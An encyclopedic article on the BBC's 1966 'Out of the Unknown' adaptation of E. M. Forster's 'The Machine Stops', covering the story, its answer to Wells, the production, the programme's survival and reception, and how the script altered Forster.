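# The Machine Stops (BBC, 1966): the television version of E. M. Forster's story and its warning about dependence on machines

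## Forster's story and the world of the Machine

*The Machine Stops* is a science fiction television play about people who live alone underground, in the care of a worldwide Machine, and die when it fails. It opened the second series of BBC2's anthology *Out of the Unknown* at 9.30 pm on 6 October 1966, according to We Are Cult's *Saviour machine*. Philip Saville directed it from a script by Kenneth Cavander and Clive Donner. Archive TV Musings' *Out of the Unknown* (2014) credits Yvonne Mitchell as Vashti, the contented mother, and Michael Gothard as Kuno, her rebellious son.

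E. M. Forster (1879–1970), the English author of *Howards End* and *A Passage to India*, mostly wrote realistic fiction about his own society, and "The Machine Stops" is the only science fiction he published, as LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* points out. *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* printed the story in November 1909, 57 years before the BBC version. It next appeared in Forster's *The eternal moment, and other stories* (1928), with a prefatory note in which he dated all six stories in the book to before 1914 and doubted that he would write more of the kind. The *Collected Short Stories* of 1947 combined that volume with an earlier one, *The Celestial Omnibus*, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Forster, E M*.

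### Life in the room

The story begins in a small hexagonal room, which Forster compares to the cell of a bee. It holds an armchair and a reading-desk. Light, fresh air and music fill the room, though it has no lamps, vents or instruments. Vashti sits in the armchair. She is about five feet tall, toothless, hairless and white as a fungus. Buttons and switches cover the walls. They bring her food, clothing and literature, and the hot-bath button raises a basin of imitation marble out of the floor. If she falls ill, a medical apparatus drops from the ceiling and puts a thermometer in her mouth.

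Vashti knows several thousand people and almost never meets one. They talk to her through speaking-tubes, and she sees them on a round plate she holds in her hands. The plate takes about fifteen seconds to glow blue and show a face, and the picture leaves out nuances of expression. When Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, breaks off mid-sentence, Vashti thinks he looks sad but cannot be sure, and she reflects that the plate is good enough for all practical purposes. Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, argues that she contradicts herself, because she would not have wondered about his sadness if the general picture were enough.

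People spend their time exchanging "ideas". Vashti lectures for ten minutes on Australian music to an audience listening from their own armchairs, then listens to someone else's lecture on the sea. Friends ring to ask whether she has had any ideas lately. She has none, so she passes on one of Kuno's, that a certain group of stars resembles a man with a sword. He has rediscovered Orion, but she tells them she doubts there is much in the idea. She dislikes looking at things and says it gives her no ideas.

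A Central Committee nominally runs this world and publishes the Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press in any situation. Under the Book's rules, a parent's duties end at birth. Public nurseries raise the children, and officials kill any infant who seems likely to grow too strong, reasoning that an athlete would be miserable in a room. Adults may ask for euthanasia, which the system rations so that deaths do not exceed births. The most severe punishment is Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, where everyone expects the air to kill the victim. After a revolt called the Great Rebellion, the authorities left the bones of the expelled around the exits as a lesson. The Mending Apparatus, a part of the Machine, repairs the rest of it and has its own committee to receive complaints.

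### Vashti's journey and Kuno's escape

Forster divides the story into three parts. In "The Air-Ship", Kuno asks his mother, Vashti, to visit him because he has something to say that he will not say through the Machine. She puts him off. When she opens her door, the tunnel outside frightens her so much that she shuts it again. Eventually she makes the two-day flight. Nearly everything about it distresses her, including the smell of the ship, the stars, a beam of sunlight, and an attendant who puts out a hand to stop her falling. A passenger drops his copy of the Book and leaves it there because the ship has no mechanical floor to lift it. Vashti has the blinds drawn over the Himalayas, and later hides the Caucasus and Greece herself, saying that there are no ideas in them.

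"The Mending Apparatus" consists mostly of Kuno's account of going outside without a permit, for which the Committee has threatened him with Homelessness. He began by walking up and down the railway platform near his room until "near" and "far" meant something to him again, near being a place he could reach quickly on foot. He then reasoned that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts. He found one behind the tiles of a tunnel, trained his arms until he could hold a pillow at full stretch, and climbed. At the top he jumped in the dark for the handle of a great metal stopper. The pressure of the air below blew the stopper out of the ground with Kuno hanging on to it, and he landed in a grassy hollow in Wessex.

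The natural air hurt Kuno. He survived because the Machine's air rose through the shaft after him and collected in the hollow, where he could breathe it between short rushes up the slope to look at the hills. The flow stopped when the Mending Apparatus sealed the gap in the tunnel. The Apparatus then came up the shaft as long white worms, which stripped the hollow of everything movable and dragged him down with the ferns and brushwood. He tells Vashti that he called for help as he fought them, and that a woman came and was killed by a worm. Vashti, who has always understood that nothing higher than a fern lives on the surface, decides that he is mad and goes home.

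As he is dying, Kuno speaks again of the surface people and claims more than before, saying that he has seen them, spoken to them and loved them. Forster never shows them directly, so the reader has only Kuno's word for this, though the ending depends on his being right.

### How the Machine fails

The third part, "The Homeless", covers the following years. By then nobody understands the Machine as a whole, which is the oldest cause of its breakdown. The "master brains" who once did are dead. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion. Every worker knows his own duties better than before but understands less of his neighbour's. This does no visible harm for a long time, since the directions presumably cover whatever the master brains foresaw. But no one can now diagnose a fault that spreads from one portion to another, and no teacher is left who could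 train someone to do it.

Next the Committee abolishes respirators, and with them the motor vehicles that carried occasional visitors across the surface. Hardly anyone objects. A few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subjects, until they find that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they compile it from earlier lectures on the sea. One celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of eight intermediaries, the more the better. Without respirators, people can no longer leave if they later need to, or gather the only evidence that could correct a false belief about the surface. Jonsson regards this as the society's central weakness, because it has shut out the wider environment completely and so cannot respond to it.

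Religion returns at about the same time. Vashti used to kiss her Book in private, half ashamed, and insist to Kuno that she worshipped nothing. Now people pray openly to the lifts, the blue plates or the Mending Apparatus, and anyone who rejects the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness. The Machine is still a human tool in theory, but people treat its operating manual as scripture. Jonsson explains that an incomplete survival handbook is still useful, but is fatal to people who treat it as complete and dismiss every other source. Kuno had already found one error in the Book, its claim that there are no exits except the official ones. Worship also makes it hard to take a correct warning seriously. When Kuno, who now lives near his mother, tells her that the Machine is stopping, she laughs. "It would be impious if it was not mad," she tells a friend, who does not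 understand what Kuno's warning means.

Small faults follow. Gasping sighs spoil the music, a jarring noise interrupts a friend's thoughts, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that it only takes personal complaints through the Mending Apparatus committee. That committee won't tell her whether others have complained, because the question is "unmechanical". So every complaint ends up with the body responsible for the fault, and no complainant can find out how widespread the trouble is. After a while people stop minding, and Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. Forster explains that human tissue has grown so subservient that it adapts to any caprice of the Machine. Once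 people accept a fault, they no longer treat it as a sign that something is wrong.

People finally protest when their beds fail to appear, all over the world on the same day. They cannot adapt to going without sleep, and they talk angrily of a saboteur and of punishing him with Homelessness. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus then confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, which calms everyone. The celebrated lecturer asks for patience with an apparatus that has treated them so well, and his audience applauds.

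The failure of the Mending Apparatus is the worst news in the story, and the applause shows how little anyone understands it. While the Apparatus worked, it could repair any other part of the Machine. Once it fails, faults accumulate, and there are no human repairers to take over. The authorities eventually ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, although it is in France. The light dims, the air turns foul, and the machinery of euthanasia breaks down too.

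The Machine's communication system fails everywhere at once, without further warning, while Vashti is lecturing, and she notices only that the applause has stopped. Then the hum of the Machine, which she has heard since birth, ceases, and the silence kills many thousands outright. Her door still opens because it works on a simple hinge that doesn't depend on the power station. In the tunnel beyond it, she finds people fighting, or screaming for trains, for euthanasia, or for the respirators they gave up without protest. Later, when the fighting has given way to groans, she hears Kuno weeping in the dark and crawls to him over the bodies of the dead. They touch and kiss, and he tells her that the people hiding on the surface will carry on. When she says that some fool will start the Machine again, he answers that humanity has learnt its lesson. An air-ship then crashes through the city and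 kills them both.

Forster's narrator mourns mankind as "strangled in the garments that he had woven", garments that did no harm while people could take them off at will. Jonsson thinks the narrator blames the wrong thing. Human beings depended on tools for survival long before the "centuries of wrong" in the story and could never shed them. On Jonsson's reading, the Machine's people die because they adapted themselves to their tools and stopped adapting the tools to the world outside, which left them in an evolutionary dead end. This explanation fits the stages of the collapse well, since each one removes some means of noticing a fault or acting on it. But it does not cover all of Forster's objections to the Machine. Vashti's life was already a poor one when every button worked, and she and Kuno weep at the end chiefly for "the sin against the body".

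### Forster's answer to Wells

In the introduction to the 1947 collection, Forster called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells", as quoted by LitCharts. He did not say which one. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, identifies it as *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), with its multi-tiered underground London, and LitCharts allows that it could be *The Time Machine*. Most critics choose *A Modern Utopia* (1905), and the word "heaven" supports their reading, because Wells presented the world of that book as desirable, unlike the future in *The Time Machine*, where Morlocks eat Eloi.

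In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) describes a single World State that owns all the land and, directly or through local authorities, every source of energy. It ensures that each citizen has proper housing, food, clothing and health. Machines take over routine work until no labouring class remains, and Wells sees "no limit to the invasion of life by the machine". His example is a bedroom at an inn, where six switches beside a thermometer warm the floor, the mattress and the walls, a silent fan changes the air, soap drops from a dispenser, and the bed tips up to air when the guest turns a handle. The room clearly resembles Vashti's, but the inn has windows, each with a view of the mountains, and a bowl of Alpine flowers on the sill.

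Flaherty (2020) argues in *‘The Machine Stops’* that Forster answered Wells at almost every level, parodying his policies on the family, euthanasia and expulsion as well as the details of daily life. In Flaherty's account, Forster thought Wells a poor judge of unintended consequences and believed that a plan for health, travel and initiative would end in sickness, uniformity and credulity. Forster's one remark of 1947 is not enough to support so detailed a case, which has to rest on the parallels between the two texts, some of which are strong. The point about initiative matters most, because Wells did not overlook it. He wrote that the State exists for individuals, left new machinery and new methods to private experiment, and imagined a population constantly on the move.

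Forster disagrees with Wells about whether people would stay like that once a system met all their needs. Wells blamed the ugliness of the machine age on bad social organisation and thought that smashing every machine would fix nothing. In the story, better organisation would not help much either. The Central Committee is no tyrant, and Forster writes that it merely announced the end of respirators and the return of religion, yielding to a pressure whose source no one knew.

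## How the BBC made the programme and how it was received

*Out of the Unknown* was an anthology of science fiction plays, most based on published stories. Irene Shubik created it and produced its first two series. She had been a science fiction fan since university, and in 1961 she suggested a similar anthology to Sydney Newman, then head of drama at ABC Television, an ITV company. This became *Out of This World*, which ran for thirteen episodes in 1962 with Boris Karloff as host. Shubik was its story editor, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. She and Newman both moved to the BBC, where *Out of the Unknown* began on 4 October 1965.

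Shubik wanted science fiction that commented on the present. theartsdesk's *Sci-Fi Week* quotes her as calling the best of it "the nearest modern approach to the medieval romance, the fable" and to satirists like Swift. Forster's story fits that description. She was also short of material, and recalled, "I had to read hundreds of stories to pick a dozen." Some would have cost far too much to stage, others were too slight to fill an hour, and many authors were difficult about rights.

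Finding someone to adapt a story could be just as hard. Mark Bould's blog post on "Some Lapse of Time", a play from the first series, describes four writers' involvement with a Ray Bradbury story. The first ignored the cost and logistics of television drama. The second, Terry Nation, wrote a script that Shubik found vulgar. The third declined to revise it, and the fourth cut it to length and rewrote the dialogue. After that, a finished script based on an E. M. Forster story must have been appealing.

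By the end of its first run, the series was BBC2's second most popular drama, behind the imported Western *The Virginian*. BBC2 ordered thirteen more plays, usually 50 minutes long instead of 60, and Shubik chose *The Machine Stops* as the first.

### Where the script came from

Kenneth Cavander and Clive Donner had written their script years before Shubik took it up, and accounts differ on what happened in between. According to Cult TV Lounge's *The Machine Stops* (2015), they adapted the story for television in 1959 and the BBC approved a production, but the project got lost in bureaucracy until Shubik rescued it in 1965. The blog gives no source for this. According to the other account, film studios had been rejecting the script for some years. They had also been rejecting another script from Shubik's new series, an adaptation of Mordecai Roshwald's nuclear war novel *Level 7* that J.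 B. Priestley had begun as a possible feature film.

*Forster on the Air* (Fordoński, 2024) surveys the radio and television versions of Forster's work. It credits Cavander and Donner and gives the broadcast date, but it does not trace the script's earlier history. Its information about Forster's dealings with broadcasters and film companies still helps in judging the two accounts.

The BBC had already considered the story in March 1951, when a reader in its Drama Scripts Department called it "rather Wells in barley water", meaning a weak dilution of H. G. Wells. By 1959 broadcasters were more interested in Forster as a source of television drama. The ITV company Granada had broadcast *A Room with a View*, the first television play made from his fiction, in July 1958. The BBC filmed Forster in Cambridge that December and showed the result just after his 80th birthday, but it did not broadcast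 its own television play from his work until *Where Angels Fear to Tread* in October 1963. A BBC commission in 1959 that never reached the screen would therefore make sense, though Fordoński mentions no such project.

Forster's dislike of the cinema casts doubt on the studio account. Throughout his life he refused to authorise films of his novels. Frank Hauser, who directed the stage version of *A Passage to India*, remembered Paramount spending two hours raising its offer for that book from $50,000 to $250,000, without success. Forster also rejected a film of it by the Indian director Satyajit Ray. He was much more willing to allow television versions. Santha Rama Rau, who wrote the stage version, recalled that he "readily gave permission to the BBC" to televise it. The films he refused were all of novels, and he may have felt differently about a short story. But two writers who knew his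 views would have had good reason to try television first. Donner, however, was a film director, whose *The Caretaker* came out in 1963, and he would have known which studios to approach.

The two accounts may well describe successive stages. Cavander and Donner could have written the script for the BBC in 1959, taken it to film studios when the BBC did not produce it, and then sold it to Shubik. That order fits both accounts, but it is a reconstruction, and confirming it would require the BBC's files or the writers' correspondence. Both accounts agree that Shubik took over an existing script, so the adaptation was not written to suit her series or the mood of 1966.

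### Building the Machine in a studio

Shubik later called it "the most complex and technically demanding script I have ever had". She gave it to Philip Saville, who was known for experimenting. Directors UK (2017), the directors' professional association, credits him with more than 40 plays for ITV's *Armchair Theatre* and a BAFTA for *Hamlet at Elsinore*. According to We Are Cult, he began recording in August 1966, about two months before the broadcast.

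Norman James designed the large, complicated sets. Cult TV Lounge reports that he and Saville agreed they should look futuristic and also slightly Edwardian, so that viewers would see the future as someone in Forster's time might have imagined it. The blog considers the sets superb and somewhat womb-like, which suits people who have never learnt to live outside the Machine. The Edwardian element seems to have been subtle, since We Are Cult's sympathetic account describes the sets entirely in 1960s terms: geodesic structures, moving parts, pulsating membranes, and projections in the style of Op Art, the abstract art of the period whose patterns seem to flicker or move.

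The most ambitious piece of construction was a working monorail that ran through the corridors of the Machine. One of James's children, commenting on the We Are Cult article about fifty years later, remembered him complaining about the budget and having to argue to keep the monorail. The limits discouraged him, and he left the BBC soon afterwards to work on commercials. Cult TV Lounge, however, describes him as confident that he could do the story justice on very little money. He may have felt both at different stages of the work.

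Saville used the camera and the vision mixer to get effects that the sets could not provide. We Are Cult singles out a shot in which he superimposed Kuno's climb towards the surface on the face of his mother, Vashti, so that the ladder leads straight to her eye. He also cut quickly between shots and used inlay, an electronic technique that fills a masked-off part of one camera's picture with the image from another. Inlay let a director place an actor in a space without having it built at full size.

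Brian Hodgson of the BBC Radiophonic Workshop, which made electronic music and effects, supplied what the BBC called "special sound". We Are Cult describes it as a throb. For the series in general, according to theartsdesk, the Workshop's staff built up sounds by recording, cutting and rejoining tape. A continuous electronic pulse suited the constant hum of Forster's Machine.

The small cast had only two main speaking parts. Yvonne Mitchell had appeared with Peter Cushing in the BBC's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about a decade earlier, according to Archive TV Musings. The make-up team flattened her hair under a bald cap so that she looked unhealthy and not quite human, and Saville relied heavily on close-ups of her face. According to Gary Couzens's review for The Digital Fix (2014), she is the only lead actor in the surviving episodes with a "starring" credit at the beginning. Michael Gothard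 was almost unknown. In a 1973 interview with the magazine *Petticoat*, transcribed on the fan site michael_gothard_archive, he called the programme his "next big break" after the film *Herostratus*. He kept his long hair for the part, which in We Are Cult's view unsubtly marks Kuno as a 1960s rebel. The Notastalker film database lists Niké Arrighi in the smaller role of the airship attendant.

### Film, videotape and survival

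In the mid-1960s, the BBC normally made studio drama with several electronic cameras at once and recorded it on videotape. Tape was awkward to edit, and the production team expected this programme to need a lot of editing, so they recorded it on 35mm film instead.

That decision has caused some confusion about how Saville shot it. Molly Plowright, who reported on it for *The Times* in 1967, called it a film, but she had seen it at a film festival. Cult TV Lounge treats it as videotaped studio drama and considers its studio-bound feel an advantage for a play about a stifling, enclosed world.

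The programme could look studio-bound and still have a 35mm negative. The BBC could telerecord a programme by filming the output of its electronic cameras from a high-quality screen, and it sometimes did this when the editing was complicated. The crew in the studio would have seen an ordinary video production, but the editor would have received film to cut. Saville probably made at least part of the programme this way, because he used inlay, which combined the signals from electronic cameras. He may have shot other material directly on film.

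Using film also improved the programme's chances of survival. Videotape was expensive and reusable, and in the early 1970s the BBC routinely wiped old programmes to record new ones over them. Film negatives could not be reused this way. Nine of the thirteen plays in the second series are lost. *The Machine Stops* is the only play from the two black-and-white series that survives in its original broadcast form, and its negative still exists. The other surviving plays from those years are copies. One of them, *Level Seven*, was recovered only in January 2006, from the archives of a European broadcaster.

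Using film removed the usual reason for destroying a programme, though an archive could still throw the negative away. It also meant that this programme's survival did not depend on a foreign station having kept a copy.

### First showing, repeat and prize

The BBC promoted the programme heavily. Its listings magazine, the *Radio Times*, put a photograph of Mitchell on the cover and ran a preview of the new series by the series' script editor, Michael Imison. BBC2 broadcast the programme on Thursday 6 October. The channel was only two and a half years old, and many households still had sets that could not receive it.

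No audience figure for the programme has come to light, and neither has a review from October 1966, although newspaper archives may still contain reviews. We Are Cult writes that the programme was well received at the time, but the only evidence it offers is a prize from the following summer.

In April 1967 the programme opened a run of *Out of the Unknown* repeats on BBC1. The listing, which the fan site michael_gothard_archive reproduces, described science fiction as "in" and cited booming book sales and the growing number of science fiction films. The site assumes that a much wider audience saw this showing. BBC1 reached more homes, but the repeat went out at 11 pm, when many viewers would have gone to bed.

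*The Machine Stops* won first prize at the fifth International Science Fiction Film Festival in Trieste, Italy, on 17 July 1967. The BBC had not entered the festival before. Plowright's report appeared in *The Times* the next day, and later writers have often borrowed its praise, especially the phrase "a haunting film". She also admired Mitchell's "beautifully judged performance" and thought Gothard "able and promising in his first television part".

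Nine months after the first broadcast, when the programme had just won a prize, Plowright wrote that "when first shown it got largely overlooked". Her comments are sometimes quoted as evidence that it had good reviews when it came out, but they show nearly the opposite. She gave no figures, and she may have meant that critics had ignored it, or viewers, or both. Still, hers is the earliest known published comment on how the broadcast was received, and nothing from October 1966 contradicts it.

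She also said that the festival's organisers wanted serious films but could not find enough of them. Most of what she saw that week was competent "B" pictures, with a few outstanding moments, including *The Machine Stops*. The prize shows that an international festival rated a BBC studio play above cinema films, though in a modest year. The BBC entered another play from the series, *Beach Head*, in 1968 and did not win.

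Plowright wrongly dated the story to 40 years earlier, when it was nearly 58 years old, perhaps because she was thinking of the 1928 collection. She also praised the programme as a piece "of Wellsian stature", although Forster had written the story against Wells.

The programme had at least one showing abroad. The Canberra Times (1969) previewed it on 28 July for broadcast on Australia's ABC-TV the following evening. The preview mostly summarises the plot, presenting it as a struggle for freedom by a young man it calls "Kuna".

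### The 2014 DVD

For decades after that, most people who wanted to see the programme had to rely on private copies. One reader of We Are Cult remembered first watching it on a copy lent by a friend. The British Film Institute (BFI) released the series on DVD on 27 October 2014, in a seven-disc set of all 20 surviving episodes out of 49. The BFI's press release (2014) lists a new documentary, eleven commentaries by cast and crew, and a booklet with essays by Mark Ward, an expert on the series. Saville, then in his eighties, took part in the commentaries. According to Fordoński, the set is the only commercial release of any screen version of Forster made before David Lean's 1984 film of *A Passage to India*.

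The release prompted more published reviews of the programme than are known from the 1960s. theartsdesk gave the whole set five stars. Couzens called *The Machine Stops* "possibly the most celebrated" episode and praised Saville's direction and James's design. Archive TV Musings also thought much of the episode's power came from its visuals, and singled out the scenes in which Kuno first goes outside. The reviewer thought the sets looked solid despite the budget. The only part of the design that a reviewer has mocked is the robotic arms that come down from the ceiling when Vashti calls for a doctor. They reminded We Are Cult of *The Wrong Trousers*, the 1993 Wallace and Gromit animation.

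The BFI's essay *Out of the Unknown*, printed in full in the DVD booklet, argues that Cavander and Donner's script strengthened Forster's comment on technology and added one on the growing decadence of a generation that wanted a more hedonistic life. The essay cites no scene or line as evidence of this second comment, which would have been a pointed one for viewers in 1966. If the script dates from 1959 and the writers didn't revise it later, it predates most of the social changes the essay alludes to.

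Reviewers disagree most about the acting and dialogue. Archive TV Musings found the message unsubtle and the lines unnatural, and warned that some viewers might find the heightened pace less rewarding than the character-led plays of the first series. But it also thought both leads brought their characters to life, and called their final scene very touching. We Are Cult considered Mitchell brilliant but the performances in general a bit mannered. Cult TV Lounge thought Gothard's theatrical, eccentric manner worked, and that Mitchell won sympathy for a woman who is extremely distant emotionally and doesn't know her life is a tragedy. Naturalism would have been an odd choice for Vashti, who has spent her life talking to people through a screen and is frightened of being touched.

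## What the programme kept from Forster and what it changed

Cavander and Donner kept nearly all of Forster's main events but changed how the audience learns about them and, in places, who seems to be to blame. The novelist James Bow (2014), in a blog post called *The Machine Stops*, thought they treated the material with reverence, and the outline of the plot supports this. The details are harder to establish because they have to come from a handful of reviews and synopses, of which We Are Cult's is the fullest. A short review can easily leave out a scene, so the writers didn't necessarily cut the scenes that reviewers don't mention. Some reviewers also knew the story and may have filled gaps from memory.

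### Vashti's room and her Friend

In both the story and the programme, Vashti lives in a cell, avoids meeting anyone and lectures on the music of the Australian period. The writers followed Forster closely in one exchange, which We Are Cult transcribes. A voice asks Vashti whether she has had any ideas recently, and she replies, "None of my own". Forster gives the same question and answer as reported speech, in a quick summary of her calls.

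The voice belongs to a character called Friend. Filmbladet's *The Machine Stops*, an entry in a Swedish film database, lists Jane Jordan Rogers in the part. Forster's story has no single equivalent. In its third part, Vashti calls one friend who can't make sense of Kuno's warning, another who hears a jarring noise, and a third who is "a specialist in sympathy". The programme seems to have merged some of these people into one role, which gave Vashti a regular confidante and kept the cast small. The generic name preserves some of Forster's joke that her friends are interchangeable.

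Several smaller differences concern daily life:

| Subject | The story | The programme | Who describes the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical help | Kuno telegraphs Vashti's doctor after she says she is unwell | Vashti summons the doctor herself | We Are Cult |
| Sympathy | Vashti calls a friend who specialises in it | A button supplies a sympathetic word | Plowright |
| Walking | Vashti totters, but walks to the car, the lift and the air-ship | Kuno is unusual because he can stand for minutes and walk short distances | Cult TV Lounge |
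| Euthanasia | Vashti sometimes asks for it after a bad lecture, and the Machine refuses | Someone mentions instant, painless euthanasia | The BFI's essay |

The most important change may be to walking. We Are Cult also mentions early scenes in which Kuno attempts "independent movement", so the programme probably made its people feebler than Forster's and made walking a small act of rebellion. No published description of the programme mentions the rationing of euthanasia or the killing of strong infants.

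### Kuno's requests and his escape

Forster covers the refusal to let Kuno become a father in three short sentences that interrupt Kuno's account of his escape. The Committee has turned him down because he is not a type "that the Machine desired to hand on". Earlier in the story, an air-ship passenger's muscles fail him when he drops his Book. He is on his way home from Sumatra, where the authorities had sent him to father children, which makes Kuno's rejection crueller.

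In the programme, the refusal to let Kuno become a father helps drive the plot. According to We Are Cult, he wants to get out, and his application for fatherhood fails because he is developing too much muscle tone. The synopsis on michael_gothard_archive adds that he asks to visit the surface and that all his requests are refused.

That second refusal, if the synopsis is accurate, changes the nature of the society. Forster's Kuno never applies for a permit. His mother tells him that going outside is legal for anyone with a respirator and an Egression-permit, but that spiritually minded people don't do it. His phrase "a way of my own" horrifies her. Kuno feels the same inhibition, and on the railway he fears a live rail less than doing something the Machine has not contemplated. The story's society rarely has to forbid anything, because hardly anyone wants what it doesn't provide. On screen,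 Kuno faces an authority that keeps refusing him. This more familiar conflict is easier to dramatise in 50 minutes, but it makes the oppression look more deliberate.

In Forster's story, Kuno describes his escape afterwards to his mother, Vashti, who sighs, shakes her head and wearily tells him to go on. The programme shows the escape, though descriptions of the programme don't make clear whether viewers see the climb as it happens or in flashback during Vashti's visit.

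Showing the escape matters most for the role of the woman Kuno meets. In the story, he breaks off twice and tells his mother, Vashti, that there is a part she will never know. As she is leaving, he finally bursts out that a woman came to help him and that a worm pierced the woman's throat. He calls the woman luckier than himself. The next sentence is "He was mad." This is Vashti's opinion in the narrator's voice, and a reader could share it at that point.

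A viewer can't doubt Kuno's report of survivors as easily as a reader can. We Are Cult describes Kuno coming across a girl who lives wild above ground, which shows him that his whole life has rested on a lie, and michael_gothard_archive confirms that the Machine kills her. Because the girl appears on screen, Vashti is plainly wrong to disbelieve him. The programme loses some of Forster's suspense, but his hope of survivors no longer rests on the word of one exhausted man. Neither account explains whether the girl dies trying to help Kuno, as the woman does in the story.

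We Are Cult also reports that Kuno finds the surface habitable in the programme. In Forster's story, he survives there only with the help of air from below. If the programme left this out, its official warnings about the surface are completely false, whereas Forster's are partly true for anyone raised underground.

The programme also changed the creatures that recapture Kuno. Forster's white worms are the Mending Apparatus making a repair, and they take the ferns along with Kuno. The narrator later says that Kuno had only "compared" the Apparatus to worms, so the reader never gets a neutral description, but the production had to choose a shape. We Are Cult describes tentacles that come out of the ground to capture Kuno, and the Canberra Times wrote of "the forces of The Machine" dragging him back. Both make the repair sound like a pursuit, although Forster's Kuno also believes that the Apparatus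 is after him. No published description of the programme names the Mending Apparatus or mentions its breakdown.

### The air-ship, the monorail and the Book

Forster's story has both a railway and an air-ship, so the programme's working monorail need not be a substitute for the air-ship. In the story, a car takes Vashti along a tunnel to the lift for the air-ship, and at the other end she reaches Kuno's room by "tubular railway". The programme evidently kept the air-ship, because Notastalker and Filmbladet both list Niké Arrighi as its attendant. The two databases may share a source, but the role is unlikely to have been invented if the play had no air-ship.

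It is unclear how much of Vashti's journey the programme kept. Forster uses the journey for some of his best comedy. Vashti is outraged when the attendant puts out a hand to steady her, and shortly afterwards she, the attendant and another passenger take turns exclaiming how they have advanced, thanks to the Machine. No reviewer mentions either scene, or the air-ship that crashes through the city at the end of the story.

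The most important question that the published descriptions leave open is whether the programme kept the religion of the Machine. They don't mention Vashti kissing the Book, people praying to the lifts, or the creed of "undenominational Mechanism". The BFI's essay mentions worship of technology, but as part of Forster's original warning. Its examples of faith in the series are other plays, such as *The Prophet*, in which robots develop a religion. Without the worship, the programme would need some other reason for Vashti to dismiss her son's warning.

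The programme did keep Kuno's appeal to God. In the story, when Vashti says that the Machine has been most merciful, he answers, "I prefer the mercy of God." Plowright quotes the programme's Kuno as wanting to go outside "and entrust myself to the mercy of God", which turns the retort into a wish.

### The warning and the last meeting

In the story, Kuno calls Vashti years after her visit, refusing to show his face, and tells her only that the Machine is stopping and that he knows the signs. The narrator has already told the reader that nobody understands the whole system. In the programme, according to Archive TV Musings, Kuno himself tells her that the Machine is slowly dying and nobody knows how to repair it. He analyses the problem better than Forster's Kuno does, which makes Vashti's refusal to listen harder to excuse.

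In We Are Cult's account of the ending, Vashti and her son Kuno find each other in the corridors while people panic and scream. Kuno is mortally wounded, and as he dies in her arms, Vashti admits that mankind made a mistake in letting the Machine take over their lives.

Forster's scene is darker and quieter. The fighting is over, and Vashti has only the voice of her son, Kuno, to guide her to him. She never judges the Machine. The narrator explains what they have both understood, and Kuno says that humanity has learnt its lesson.

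Her admission on screen completes a change of heart that viewers can follow, and probably helps make the scene as touching as reviewers found it. But it also settles something Forster left in doubt. His Vashti has lost her faith in the Machine and has no more faith in people, and her last words in the story are that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow. No description records whether she still says this in the programme, or whether Kuno still promises that the people on the surface will carry on. The synopsis on michael_gothard_archive ends with the death of everyone in the civilisation.

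### What replaces the narrator

Forster's narrator often speaks as if he agreed with the society he describes, and the reader has to notice what is wrong. He says of the killing of strong babies that "it would have been no true kindness to let an athlete live". When the Committee bans racing the sun in aeroplanes, he says the ban was doubtless right. Actors, sets and a camera can't easily reproduce a narrator who sounds reasonable while defending something monstrous. A scriptwriter can give such lines to a character, but the audience then takes them as that character's opinion and knows whom to disagree with.

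The narrator's general explanations are also hard to film. "Year by year it was served with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence" covers a long decline in one sentence. The programme apparently gave some of these explanations to Kuno, in his warning, and to Vashti, in her confession.

In Forster's story, the blue plate on which people see each other doesn't transmit nuances of expression. Saville's close-ups show television viewers the expressions that the characters have learnt to do without, even though the viewers are also watching on a screen. Mitchell could show fear or tenderness in Vashti, who would deny feeling either.

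Saville lays a shot of Kuno's ladder over Vashti's face, putting both on screen at once, whereas Forster has to alternate between Kuno's narrative and Vashti's sighs. We Are Cult thinks the image sums up the void between mother and son, and it certainly contrasts his physical effort with her stillness. But the ladder leads to her eye, so the shot can also suggest that Kuno is climbing towards her as well as away, and that he most needs her to see. Vashti hates looking at things, and Forster's Kuno pleads with her and all the other lecturers to see "that it is we that are dying".

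The shot can't convey what Kuno says about the climb in Forster's story, where he hears the spirits of the dead workmen encouraging him, feels that he is comforting the unborn, and imagines humanity naked, without tubes or buttons. The programme may keep some of this as dialogue, but the picture alone makes his escape more physical and less visionary.

### Did the script comment on the 1960s?

The BFI's essay, probably by Mark Ward, the DVD booklet's essayist, credits the adaptation with exploring the decadence of a generation that wanted a more hedonistic life. That theme was already in Forster's 1909 story, in which humanity "in its desire for comfort, had over-reached itself" and was sinking into decadence.

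The essay's claim about hedonism fits less well. Vashti has warm baths and music on demand, but she flinches from sunlight and touch, believes she is growing more spiritual, and sometimes asks to die when a lecture goes badly. Forster describes civilisation as a garment sewn "with the threads of self-denial". Nothing in the published descriptions of the programme makes her more pleasure-loving. She also belongs to the older generation, while the young man with long hair wants exercise, a child and the mercy of God. No reviewer reports a scene of conspicuous pleasure, which would support the claim.

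The view of Kuno as a 1960s rebel has more support. We Are Cult calls him a "classic long-haired unruly angry young man" and compares Gothard's acting to that of David Hemmings, the star of *Blow-Up* (1966). Viewers in 1966 would almost certainly have noticed the long hair. But Forster's Kuno is also hairy by the standards of his world. Vashti is bald, and she sees the hair on her son's lip as a sign that he is "reverting to some savage type". Plowright, who saw the programme in 1967, called him "a throwback", which is exactly Forster's idea. The press applied the phrase "angry young man" to John Osborne and other writers in the late 1950s, so it would suit a script from 1959 at least as well as one from 1966. Kuno's 1960s character probably comes mostly from the casting and performance. Any refusals that the writers added would have strengthened it.

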